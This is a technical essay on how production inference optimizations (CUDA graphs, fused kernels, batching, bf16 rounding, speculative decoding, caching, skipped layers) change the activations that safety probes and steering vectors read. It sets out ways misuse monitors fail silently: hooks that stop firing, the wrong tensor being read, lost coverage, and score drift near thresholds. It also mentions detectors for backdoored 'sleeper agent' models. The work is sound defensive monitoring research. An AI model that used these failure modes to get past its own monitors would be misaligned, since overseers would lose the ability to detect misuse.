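# Activation probes, steering vectors and monitors under expert routing, skipped computation, speculative decoding and caching

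## What probes and steering vectors depend on, and what a fast server changes

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a running language model and estimates from them, for example, whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an engineer adds to those internal numbers to change how the model behaves. Researchers usually build both on a plain setup that runs every layer of the model on every token and reuses no earlier work. Companies seldom serve a model that way. To cut costs, they process many users' requests together, round numbers to fewer bits, reuse earlier work, skip parts of the network, or use a smaller model to predict several words ahead. Engineers judge these techniques by speed, price and the quality of the output text. They don't usually check the internal numbers, although a frozen probe, one that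 isn't retrained for the new setup, depends entirely on them.

### How a transformer produces an activation

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it. The running vector for a token is its residual stream, and the value of that stream after a given layer is the token's activation there. For token t and layer ℓ:

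h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. At each layer, every token gets a key and a value. Each later token takes a weighted mix of the earlier values, with the weights set by how well the earlier keys match its query. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

Each layer adds its output to the activation without overwriting what is there, so an activation at layer 30 is the sum of the contributions from all layers up to 30. If the output of layer 5 changes, the change stays in the sum and also alters the input to layers 6 to 30. An activation therefore depends on the model's weights, the text up to that token, and the arithmetic the server carried out. In a research setup the arithmetic stays fixed, and people forget about it. Serving techniques change the arithmetic, which sometimes changes the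 text too.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the server processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and stores their keys and values in the key-value cache (KV cache). In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token attends to the stored keys and values, so the server need not recompute them. A monitor's read point, the layer and token position from which it takes its activation, falls in one of these phases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that classify only the prompt, so the text is fixed before the probe runs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic monitor that also follows the reply as the model generates it, so it reads activations during decode, where every token depends on the tokens the model has already generated.

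### From activation to verdict

To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts with labels (harmful or harmless, for example), run them through the model, and record the activations at the chosen layer. They then fit a weight vector w and a bias b so that the score

s = w·h + b

comes out high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, and the monitor flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

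The dot product w·h measures only how far the activation h extends along the direction w. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, it can move in 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w without affecting the score. This is why a probe can be unaffected by a good deal of disturbance and still be very sensitive to changes along w.

Probe designs differ in how much of the network they need. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector. They found that attacks succeeded more often against probes that used fewer layers, and that about 1.4% succeeded when the probe used every layer. The all-layer probe was more accurate in their tests, but it requires the server to compute every layer for every token it scores.

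The score so far belongs to one token, while the monitor has to judge a whole prompt or conversation. It must pool. Taking the mean is simplest and works badly on long inputs, because one harmful request inside a large body of code barely moves the average. In tests where Kramár and colleagues padded attack requests with whole code repositories, a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, keep the mean for training but switch at evaluation to an exponential moving average of the per-token scores,

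EMA(t) = 0.5 · s(t) + 0.5 · EMA(t−1),

and take its highest value anywhere in the text. On the padded attacks, a linear probe with exponential averaging missed under 2%. It also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, against 0.5% for the mean, which no company could live with. The probe that Kramár and colleagues settled on computes a weighted average inside sliding windows of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and keeps the highest window. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

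The pooling rule also determines how much harm one bad activation can do. If a single token's score is wrong by 1, a mean over 1,000 tokens changes by 0.001. A mean over 16 tokens, the window that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use in training, changes by about 0.06, and the moving average above changes by 0.5 at that token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a probe that reads only the last token of a question they append to the prompt, so any error in that token's score passes in full to the verdict.

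### How steering vectors work

The common recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. An engineer gathers two sets of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as honest and dishonest answers, records the activation at one layer for each example, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean of h over set A − mean of h over set B

During inference, the server adds αv to the residual stream at that layer, where α sets the strength. Some setups steer every token, while others steer only the generated ones.

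Researchers can use contrasting examples to build a probe as well as a steering vector. Anthropic built linear detectors for "sleeper agents", which are models with a hidden dangerous behaviour that a trigger sets off. It used generic pairs of examples that contained no information about the trigger, such as a question about doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The detectors reached an AUROC above 99%, which means a randomly chosen case of the bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99 times in 100.

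Steering depends on more of the server's computation than probing does. A probe needs only a correct value at the point where it reads, and later layers don't affect it. A steering vector must be added at the right layer, with a strength α that suits the size of the activations there, and all later layers must respond as they did when the engineer chose α. Steering also has no threshold that shows whether it still works in a single reply, but an engineer can instead measure how often the model shows the behaviour over many replies.

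### Who runs probes, and at what thresholds

Companies use probes because they add almost no computation. Probes read activations that the model computes anyway and normally discards, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. By contrast, screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a separate, smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added about 25% to inference costs, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. For a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe that reads every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

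Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives more detail about Anthropic's setup. A probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes whatever it flags to a separate language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the traffic is blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the same two stages. Fable's next version, released in November, has an optional fast mode that, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. That speed-up presumably means a second serving configuration for the same safeguarded model.

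Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the choice of threshold depends heavily on the false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a monitor would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million harmless exchanges. Kramár and colleagues therefore weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they choose a threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare classifiers only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because the usual AUROC is a poor measure of performance at low false-positive rates. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that in Anthropic's month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%.

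A threshold that far out in the tail makes a monitor sensitive to small drifts in its scores. As an illustration, if harmless texts had normally distributed scores and the threshold flagged 0.1% of them, a serving change that raised all scores by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the false-alarm rate to about 0.14%, an increase of some 40%. At a threshold that flagged 10%, the same drift would raise the rate to about 11.9%, an increase of about 19%. Either change would hardly affect overall accuracy.

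In a two-stage system, drift that lowers the probe's scores is worse than drift that raises them. A harmful text that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the second model, whereas a harmless text that the probe wrongly escalates takes some extra computation, and the second model can still clear it. The Anthropic system also uses the probe's score in the final decision, with a weight of 0.55 against 0.45 for the second model's score, so for escalated traffic an error in the probe affects both the escalation and the final decision.

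### Four ways a serving technique can cause failure

A fast server can change the activation a probe receives, even when the tokens are the same. The server may round more coarsely, group requests differently, send a token to a different expert, or drop small terms from a sum. The probe still receives an activation for the right token, but it differs slightly from the one the probe would have received in training.

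When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that token may differ. The probe then reads different text, for which a different verdict may well be correct. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) rightly insists on distinguishing this from a change in the activations for the same text, because a tester who compares only verdicts would blame the probe for a change in its input. The problem arises only during decoding, since a prompt monitor reads the same prompt whatever the server does.

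The activation a monitor needs may not exist, or the one it reads may belong to a discarded token. With early exit, the server stops before the last layer for tokens it classifies as easy, so a probe on a later layer has no activation to read. With prefix caching, the server loads stored keys and values for the beginning of a prompt it has processed before, and doesn't recompute the residual stream for those tokens. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, rejecting some. Activations for the rejected tokens sit in memory beside the valid ones, and a monitor that pools over all of them is scoring text that no user received. These faults lower coverage, the share of intended tokens for which the monitor has a valid activation. They are easy to overlook because a score pooled over the remaining tokens looks like any other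 score.

The effects of steering can persist in the cache because each layer's keys and values are computed from the residual stream. A vector added after layer 10 changes the cache entries from layer 11 upwards. If an operator switches the steering off halfway through a conversation, later tokens still attend to the steered entries. If requests share a cache, those entries could also reach a conversation that nobody meant to steer. Conversely, a request that needs steering may load an unsteered prefix and get a weaker effect than the engineer tuned for.

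### When a verdict survives a moved activation

For a linear probe there is an exact condition. Let the serving change turn the activation h into h + d. The new score is

s′ = w·(h + d) + b = s + w·d,

so the perturbation shifts the score by w·d and does nothing else. Call the distance between the original score and the threshold the margin, m = |s − τ|. A flagged text loses its flag only if w·d pushes the score down by at least m, and an unflagged text gains one only if w·d pushes it up by more than m. The verdict is therefore safe whenever

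|w·d| < m.

A larger shift flips the verdict only if it goes towards the threshold. A shift away from it, however large, leaves the verdict alone.

w·d equals the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. If w has length 1, the activation has length 100, and the perturbation is 1% of the activation, then d has length 1. A 1% perturbation is realistic, since Khatri measured about that much from a change of batch size alone in a common 16-bit number format. In the worst case, d points exactly along w and the score changes by 1.0. If d points in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, and the score changes by about 0.016.

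Both perturbations have the same length, so a test that measures only how far activations moved would not distinguish them. For a text with a margin of 0.5, the aligned perturbation can flip the verdict, while the random one would have to be about 32 times its typical size to do so. With a margin of 0.01, even the random perturbation has roughly a one-in-four chance of flipping the verdict. Random noise therefore changes verdicts only for texts already near the threshold, which is where Khatri's flips occurred.

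A perturbation can be dangerous even when it is nearly perpendicular to w. At a margin of 0.1, a cosine of 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees) is enough. Only 1% of the perturbation's squared length then lies along w, compared with about 0.024% for a random direction.

There are reasons to expect more alignment than the random case assumes. Rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded, and Khatri found that the noise was largest along roughly the same directions in which the activations themselves vary most. Those can be directions a probe uses. Structural changes to the computation worry me less as noise than as subtraction, one might say of skipped layers: 

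when a server leaves out a layer or an expert, d is exactly the missing output, with its sign reversed, plus whatever follows from it in later layers. If that layer or expert supplied much of the signal the probe relies on, d points against w, and harmful texts lose score while harmless ones stay where they were.

Mean pooling widens the gap between the effects of random and aligned errors. Independent random errors partly cancel, so averaging over 16 tokens cuts the typical shift from 0.016 to 0.004. An aligned error with the same sign on every token does not cancel, and the pooled score moves by the full 1.0. With max pooling, the largest random error can determine the score, but even among a million tokens it would typically be only about 0.08.

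Many probes, including Khatri's, first divide each coordinate by its spread in the training data. The condition still holds if w includes this rescaling, which can give a large weight to a coordinate that hardly varied in training. Probes that first pass the activation through a small neural network, such as the one Kramár and colleagues chose, have no single w. For small perturbations, the gradient of the score replaces w. This gradient differs from one text to the next, so an engineer has to check alignment on actual examples.

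## Getting activations out of an optimized inference engine

Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a short Python function attached to one part of a network, such as a layer. PyTorch, the library behind most open models, calls the function whenever that layer runs and passes it the layer's output. This works well in Hugging Face Transformers, a common research library. In vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines for serving models to many users, the hook may never run, leaving the probe with no input. It may also run but receive a different tensor (an array of numbers) that can be mistaken for the residual stream.

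### Why a hook stops firing

A GPU executes a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. In eager execution, Python code on the CPU launches them one at a time. *Foundry* (2026), a paper on faster server start-up, explains that each kernel finishes quickly during decode, so the launches can take a significant share of the total time. CUDA graphs avoid most of this overhead. After a few warm-up passes, the engine runs one ordinary forward pass in capture mode while Nvidia's software records every kernel launch and memory copy. The engine then replays the recording with new inputs. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that a full graph ran 1.93 times as fast as eager execution in a prefill test on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

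The recorded graph contains only GPU work. A hook can run once, while the engine captures the graph on placeholder input. During replay, the GPU still computes the activation for every token, but no Python runs inside the graph, so the hook doesn't fire and nothing collects the activations.

Engines also mix graphs with eager execution. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, vLLM by default replays one full graph for pure decode steps. For batches that include prefill, it replays several smaller graphs and runs attention eagerly between them. SGLang has an experimental full graph for prefill, but it runs a batch eagerly if the batch has more requests than the graph has slots. A hook could fire only on these eager batches, so its coverage would depend on how busy the server was, which is harder to notice than a hook that never fires.

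A recorded graph has a fixed size, so the engine pads smaller batches with dummy tokens. LMSYS notes that these pass through the dense layers like real tokens, so a monitor that copies the whole tensor has to discard them. The remaining rows belong to many users, and mixing them up would attach the verdict on one user's conversation to another's. Because requests come and go between steps and long prompts arrive in chunks, Khatri's *Undercurrent* (2026), an open-source library for running probes on live traffic, works out at every step which request and token each row belongs to.

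Fused kernels make some values unavailable even when graphs are off. A fused kernel combines several operations and keeps the intermediate results in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel, never writes out the attention scores, so a monitor can't read them unless someone changes the kernel, as ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* points out. The residual stream is easier to capture because later layers need it.

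### Ways to copy activations out

The simplest remedy is to turn graphs off, as Khatri's vLLM adapter requires. According to the ProbeX project described below, *vLLM-Lens*, a UK government plugin for probing and steering, also requires this and forces eager execution across the whole engine. Researchers can often accept the lost speed, and vLLM-Lens can run lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, across four machines. The slowdown would matter more to a company with paying users.

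vLLM has its own extraction feature, which borrows the machinery for speculative decoding. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states (another name for its activations) as input, so vLLM already had a path for delivering them. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes how the feature uses that path:

1. vLLM passes the hidden states of the chosen layers to a dummy draft model.
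2. The dummy has an attention layer with its own key-value cache. It computes no attention and simply writes the hidden states into that cache.
3. A connector, the component that vLLM uses to move cache contents elsewhere, saves them to a file.

This approach works because a hidden state, like a cache entry, belongs to one token and is valid only when the preceding text is the same. vLLM can therefore manage both the same way.

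When vLLM released hidden state extraction in version 0.18.0, the feature saved activations only for prompt tokens, so it couldn't support monitors that track the reply. The current edition of vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* lists an option to save activations for generated tokens too. The option is off by default, and the documentation for version 0.22.0 doesn't list it, so operators who run that version or an earlier one, or who keep the default, still get activations only for the prompt. The new model runner, which became the default for all models in vLLM *v0.29.0*, also supports the feature.

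The operator must also disable chunked prefill, which splits long prompts over several steps, so activations from this feature come from a different serving configuration than the usual one. The feature uses the setting that names the speculative decoding method, so it presumably can't run alongside a real draft model. The server returns a file path with its output, which suits people who collect training data but is too slow for a monitor that has to stop a reply halfway.

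*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) copies activations from inside the graph. Its library, DMI-Lib, provides a module, HookPoint, that an engineer inserts in the model code where an activation is needed. HookPoint calls a custom operator, a GPU routine registered with PyTorch, so the engine records it in the graph with the model's other operations. On each replay, the operator copies the activation into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the library reuses from the start after reaching the end. It then writes the copy's location and size into a second, much smaller ring, which a CPU thread can check with little overhead. The thread fetches the data in batches and matches them with a list of the requests and tokens in that step. The model keeps running during this work unless the buffer fills up.

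IBM's vLLM Hook changed its method during 2026. Version 0 relied on Python hooks. Version 1 (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*) builds its operations into the CUDA graphs by default and uses ordinary hooks only in eager mode. The tool can modify activations as well as read them, so an operator can add a steering vector at chosen layers and change its strength for each request.

*ProbeX* is one developer's repository for measuring what happens to a frozen linear probe on a live server. It covers vLLM and SGLang with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B on Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs. Its probes include one for refusal, which reads layer 16, and one for privacy. Like DMI-Lib, it uses a custom operator that the engine records in the graph, but its operator is simpler and copies the residual stream at one layer into a buffer at a fixed address. Later sections cover the repository's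 tests of quantization and cached prompts.

### What extraction costs

Another low-overhead approach is to summarise the data on the GPU and export only the summary. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with probes that check the key-value cache for errors. These probes don't look for harmful content, but they also have to read a model's internals under CUDA graphs. The table compares their overhead with that of the other approaches.

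| Method | Setup | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks, measured by Yu and colleagues | Hugging Face, three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, one H100, seven hooks per layer | 34.0–59.8% |
| DMI-Lib, offline | Same models and hooks | 0.4–6.8% |
| DMI-Lib, online | vLLM, hidden states of every layer, 1 to 256 requests per second | About 6% on average |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM, OPT-30B, one layer, 1,000 completions in bulk | About 20% |
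| ProbeX, graphs off | One request at a time | +194% time per output token on vLLM, +76% on SGLang |
| ProbeX, custom operator, graphs on | One request at a time | About 0% |
| Wei and colleagues, graphs on | SGLang, Qwen2.5-7B, one of 28 layers | 0.94% of throughput |
| Wei and colleagues, graphs on | Same, all layers | 10.16% of throughput |

The 20% for vLLM-Lens and the 194% for ProbeX are compatible. vLLM-Lens timed a large job with many requests on the GPU at once, so the launches took up a small share of the time. ProbeX timed a single request, where launches take up the largest share. An interactive service at a quiet hour is closer to the single request, and switching graphs off there nearly triples the time per token on vLLM.

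Two other teams found much the same pattern as the developer who reported "about 0%", a figure that would be weak evidence alone. When Yu and colleagues replaced their GPU buffer with Python callbacks, the overhead per decode step rose from 5% to 64%. Wei and colleagues found that the overhead of reading one layer was within their measurement noise. It seems safe to conclude that reading one layer adds almost no overhead as long as the graphs stay on. Reading every layer, as Anthropic's all-layer probe does, adds several percent in these tests. However, the tests involve copying the activations out or computing statistics on the cache, and a probe that scores on the GPU could add less.

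Yu and colleagues' comparison with vLLM Hook is out of date. They found that version 0 took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce the first token, even at one request per second, because each hook stopped the model while it copied data to the CPU. In version 1, hooks no longer stop the model this way, and Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as "a small decoding overhead".

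The bandwidth between GPU and CPU also limits how fast activations can be copied. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that for a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the activations from four layers take up 268 MB in a 16-bit format if each activation has 4,096 numbers. With all 325 hooks on, including attention patterns, DMI-Lib added 575% to 726% to the running time in a prefill test. The library can reduce this overhead by leaving some requests unmonitored, which cut it from 692% to 56% in one test.

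Khatri's library offers a similar choice for probes that run beside the model. With a deliberately slow probe on GPT-2, the setting that never delays the reply lost about half of the activations, and the setting that keeps every activation halved the generation speed. The library counts lost activations, and a safety team needs to check that count because the losses can't be detected from the probe's verdict alone. The problem wouldn't appear in a test with spare capacity.

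A linear probe can avoid most of this traffic by computing its dot product on the GPU and exporting only the score. In the 268 MB example, one 32-bit score per token per layer comes to about 0.13 MB.

### How reading can change the numbers

A hook that only copies a value can still change the model's output, because compilers merge neighbouring operations and a hook between two of them can prevent the merge. In the merged version, an intermediate value may stay on the chip in 32-bit precision until the next operation uses it. A hook needs the value in GPU memory, in the format the model uses for activations. This is often the 16-bit format bf16, which rounds 1.003 to 1.000. The next operation then starts from the rounded value.

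Yu and colleagues tested each type of hook on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in vLLM. Hooks on the attention values, the attention output, the feed-forward network and the final logits (the scores from which the model picks its next token) left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys changed it in bf16. In 32-bit precision, none of the hooks they could place changed the output, which is consistent with rounding being the cause.

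The changes are small, and they do little harm if the hook stays on permanently, because users then always get the model with the hook. They cause trouble when an engineer collects training activations with one set of hooks and serves the model with another. The hooks are part of the serving configuration and should be recorded with it.

Testing whether a hook changes a model's output requires two runs without the hook as a control, to show how much the output varies anyway. Wei and colleagues restarted a served DeepSeek-V4 model without changing anything and found that 2 of 8 prompts produced different text, even though the model always picked its top-scoring token. An engineer who compared one run with the hook to one without it might have blamed the hook for both differences.

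### Reading the wrong tensor

A much larger error can arise at the residual addition. In the textbook version, a layer adds its feed-forward output to the residual stream and returns the sum. vLLM's Llama layers postpone that addition, because a fused kernel at the start of the next layer can do it together with the normalization, the step that rescales the activation before the next computation. The layer therefore returns two tensors: the feed-forward output m, under the name "hidden_states", and the residual stream r without it. The activation that a probe expects is

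h = r + m.

A hook written for Hugging Face takes the first tensor, so the probe computes

w·m + b = s − w·r

where s is the correct score. The missing term w·r contains everything that the earlier layers contributed, along with the current layer's attention output. Khatri puts the relative error in the activation at "order one", meaning that it is about as large as the activation itself. By comparison, a change of batch size in a 16-bit format moved activations by only about 1% in Khatri's *Same Probe, Different Numbers*.

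Nothing crashes, because m has the same shape and number format as h, and the sigmoid still returns a probability between 0 and 1. Testing on another model may not reveal the error. vLLM's GPT-2 layers return a single tensor with the addition already done, so the same hook reads the correct value there but the wrong one on Llama. The fused kernel later overwrites both tensors, so the monitor has to compute and store the sum immediately.

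The last-layer states that vLLM's extraction feature saves lack the model's final normalization, so a probe trained on normalized states would receive inputs on the wrong scale. Common models normalize an activation by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. For an activation of length 100 with 4,096 coordinates, the root mean square is 100/64, or about 1.56. Leaving the learned weights aside, skipping normalization makes the probe's dot product 1.56 times as large but doesn't change its bias or threshold. If all activations had the same length, the probe would still rank texts in the same order, so its AUROC wouldn't change, but the threshold would be wrong.

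Layer numbers can also be off by one. *ProbeX* found that, on both engines, the sum of the two tensors at layer L matches entry L+1 in Hugging Face's list of hidden states. vLLM's extraction feature labels the last layer's output with the total number of layers, so it appears to follow Hugging Face's numbering. "Layer 16" can therefore mean two different places in the same engine. This mistake is hard to spot because neighbouring activations differ by only one layer's update.

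The remedy for all three is to run the same tokens through a reference implementation and compare the activations. Khatri does this before each release with two tiny models with random weights, one Llama-type and one GPT-2-type. Each model runs in both Hugging Face and vLLM at 32-bit precision, and the activations at the first and last layers must agree token by token to within 0.1%. The high precision keeps rounding noise low enough for a wrong tensor to stand out. In a 16-bit format, changing the batch size alone could shift the activations by more than that tolerance.

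That test runs in eager mode on toy models, so an engineer still has to repeat the comparison on the real model in its serving configuration. ProbeX did so with graphs on and reports a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with Hugging Face. It also reports an AUROC of 0.994 on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests that sound harmful. Cosine similarity is a good test for the missing residual, but it can't detect errors in scale because it ignores length. A vector and its double have a cosine of exactly 1. Even when two vectors have equal length, a cosine of 0.9999 means they differ by about 1.4% of that length. For an activation of length 100, the difference is 1.4, which in the worst case moves the score of a probe with a unit-length w by 1.4. The comparison should therefore also cover the relative error and the probe's scores.

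Validation should also start with a count. Wei and colleagues check coverage first, then whether the numbers have a plausible size, and then what they mean. They adopted this order after three faulty probes each produced "a clean exit and a wrong number": one overwrote its own records, one read memory beyond the valid data, and one was on a code path that the model never used.

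## Batching, lower precision and quantization

Batching requests, computing in 16 bits instead of 32, and storing weights in eight or four bits all slightly change the values a model computes, but every layer still runs on every token. Several teams have tested frozen probes under these conditions, and the probes mostly kept working. The exceptions show what to look for when a serving technique changes more than rounding.

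### Why a sum depends on the batch

Computers store real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the 16-bit format bf16, for example, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between the two and rounds to 256 under the standard rule. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPU kernels reduce the problem by keeping running totals in 32 bits, but different orders of addition can still produce totals that differ in their last digits, and these sometimes round to different 16-bit numbers.

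A dot product in a language model has thousands of terms, and the GPU divides the work among many processors. A kernel can keep them all busy on a large batch by giving each one different requests. A small batch would leave most of them idle, so the kernel splits a single request's sum into pieces and adds the partial sums at the end. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on AI-written GPU kernels, gives an example from attention in which the batch size determines the number of splits, and therefore which range of the stored keys and values each partial sum covers.

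*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes several more ways the batch can affect numerical results. When a model runs on several GPUs, the algorithm used to add up their results depends on how much data they send for the batch. The boundary between prefill and decode also has an effect, because attention groups the keys differently when the server prefills 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it prefills all 150. This matters for probes because an engineer who collects training activations by running finished transcripts through the model gets them all from prefill, while a monitor on live replies reads them during decode.

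According to *God Does Not Play Dice*, few operations depend on the unpredictable order in which GPU threads finish during inference, though people often blame this variation on it. A server that processed the same batch every time would usually reproduce its numbers exactly, but on a real server the batch depends on who else is sending requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials in which Qwen3-8B received the same prompt in batches of varying size and gave three or four different replies, depending on the attention kernel. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems.

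### Three number formats

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00001% | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 0.8% | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | about 0.1% | 65,504 |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. bf16 has the range of fp32 but very coarse steps. fp16 has steps eight times finer, but it can't hold numbers above 65,504. For example, fp16 stores 1.003 as about 1.0029, while bf16 stores it as 1.000.

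### Khatri's test at the prompt

Khatri's September 2026 study is the fullest test of these effects on probes. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 in all three formats. All three models are dense, so every token passes through the same network. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and spam text messages from ordinary ones. Khatri recorded activations at four depths, for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The models always picked their top-scoring token, which rules out random sampling as a cause of differences.

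Khatri trained 768 probes, a third of them linear and the rest small neural networks. Each was trained on activations at batch size 4 in one format, then tested unchanged on the other configurations. Khatri counted flips by comparing how final-layer probes trained in fp32 classified the same texts in two runs of the model, for 174 pairs of runs.

In bf16, changing the batch size moved the prompt activations by about 1.3% of their length for Llama, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Gemma. In fp16, the changes were 0.17% for Llama and 0.13% for Qwen, about an eighth as large, as expected from fp16's three extra fraction bits. In fp32, Llama's and Qwen's activations were identical to the last bit, and Gemma's differed by less than one part in a million. The differences look like rounding noise. Activations at batch sizes 4 and 16 were no further apart than those at 4 and 8, so there was no steady drift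 as batches grew, and the deeper layers were only 1.6 times as noisy as the third layer.

Matching the number format isn't enough to reproduce the training activations. For Gemma, changing the batch size within bf16 shifted activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% shift from switching fp32 to bf16 at the same batch size. Only Gemma allows this comparison, because the other two models needed a different GPU for fp32.

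The changes Khatri tried barely affected the probes. On average, they flipped 0.076% of verdicts at the last prompt token, or about one in 1,300. Accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 tests. Changing the batch size flipped 0.14% of verdicts in bf16, 0.018% in fp16 and none in fp32.

### When the text diverges

Probes that read the reply gave a different result. The table splits the texts by whether the two runs generated the same tokens at the positions Khatri checked. In the prompt row, both runs read the same input, so "diverged" refers to what the models wrote afterwards.

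| Position the probe reads | Flips, all texts | Flips, same tokens | Flips, diverged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The text had diverged in about a fifth of the comparisons, and these comparisons accounted for about 96% of the flips at token 20. Where the tokens matched, the flip rate stayed almost the same from token 5 to token 20. Even that small rate may include some undetected divergence, since two replies could differ at token 7 and agree again at token 10.

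An operator who serves a model in bf16 should expect more flips than the 2.76% average suggests. At token 20, a change of batch size flipped 3.6% of verdicts in bf16, 0.6% in fp16 and none in fp32. A switch from fp32 to bf16 flipped 4.4%. Once the text had diverged, the flip rate was between 12.5% and 15.8%, whatever the cause. The number format affected how often replies diverged but had little effect on how often verdicts flipped after that.

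The 12.9% figure shouldn't be used to predict how a monitor on a commercial service will behave. Khatri's labels describe the prompt, and a negative review stays negative whatever the model writes after it, so when two runs disagreed, one verdict was wrong. If a monitor judges the reply instead, both verdicts can be right, because the two replies can differ. Khatri's probes also read a single token, and a monitor that pools over the whole reply probably depends less on which word is at position 20.

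The late probes were already less accurate. Among texts whose tokens matched in both runs, accuracy was 94.6% at the prompt and 87.7% at token 20, which suggests that more examples lay close to the decision boundary at token 20.

### Why the model's own choice is more fragile

Changing the batch size in bf16 flipped 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt but changed the model's first generated token for 2.1% of texts, 15 times as often. The token changed more often because the model's top two candidates were more often nearly tied than the probe's score was close to its threshold.

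The model picks the token with the highest logit. Leaving aside the final normalization, the logit of token i is a dot product, zᵢ = uᵢ·h, where uᵢ is a weight vector belonging to that token. If A is the top token and a perturbation d moves the activation, B overtakes A when

(u_B − u_A)·d > z_A − z_B.

This is the same as the condition for a probe's classification to change, with the gap between the two logits in place of the probe's margin. Training pushes the two classes away from a probe's single boundary, but when a model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, nothing keeps the logits of the best two apart. For example, "But" and "However" can be almost equally good ways to start a sentence.

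A changed token can affect the rest of a reply because it becomes input for every later token, while a flipped verdict is a single error. In bf16, changing the batch size gave 25% of replies a different token at position 20, compared with 3.6% in fp16 and none in fp32. If replies kept diverging at the bf16 rate, half would differ by about token 48 and nearly all by token 300. A comparison of two bf16 serving setups on replies of ordinary length is therefore likely to involve different texts.

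### How aggregate accuracy hides flips

At token 20, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points, while 2.76% of verdicts changed, about nine times as much. Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 texts, and a serving change makes 15 correct verdicts wrong and 12 wrong ones correct. Accuracy falls by 0.3 points, but 27 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's results, the changes were almost evenly balanced, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other.

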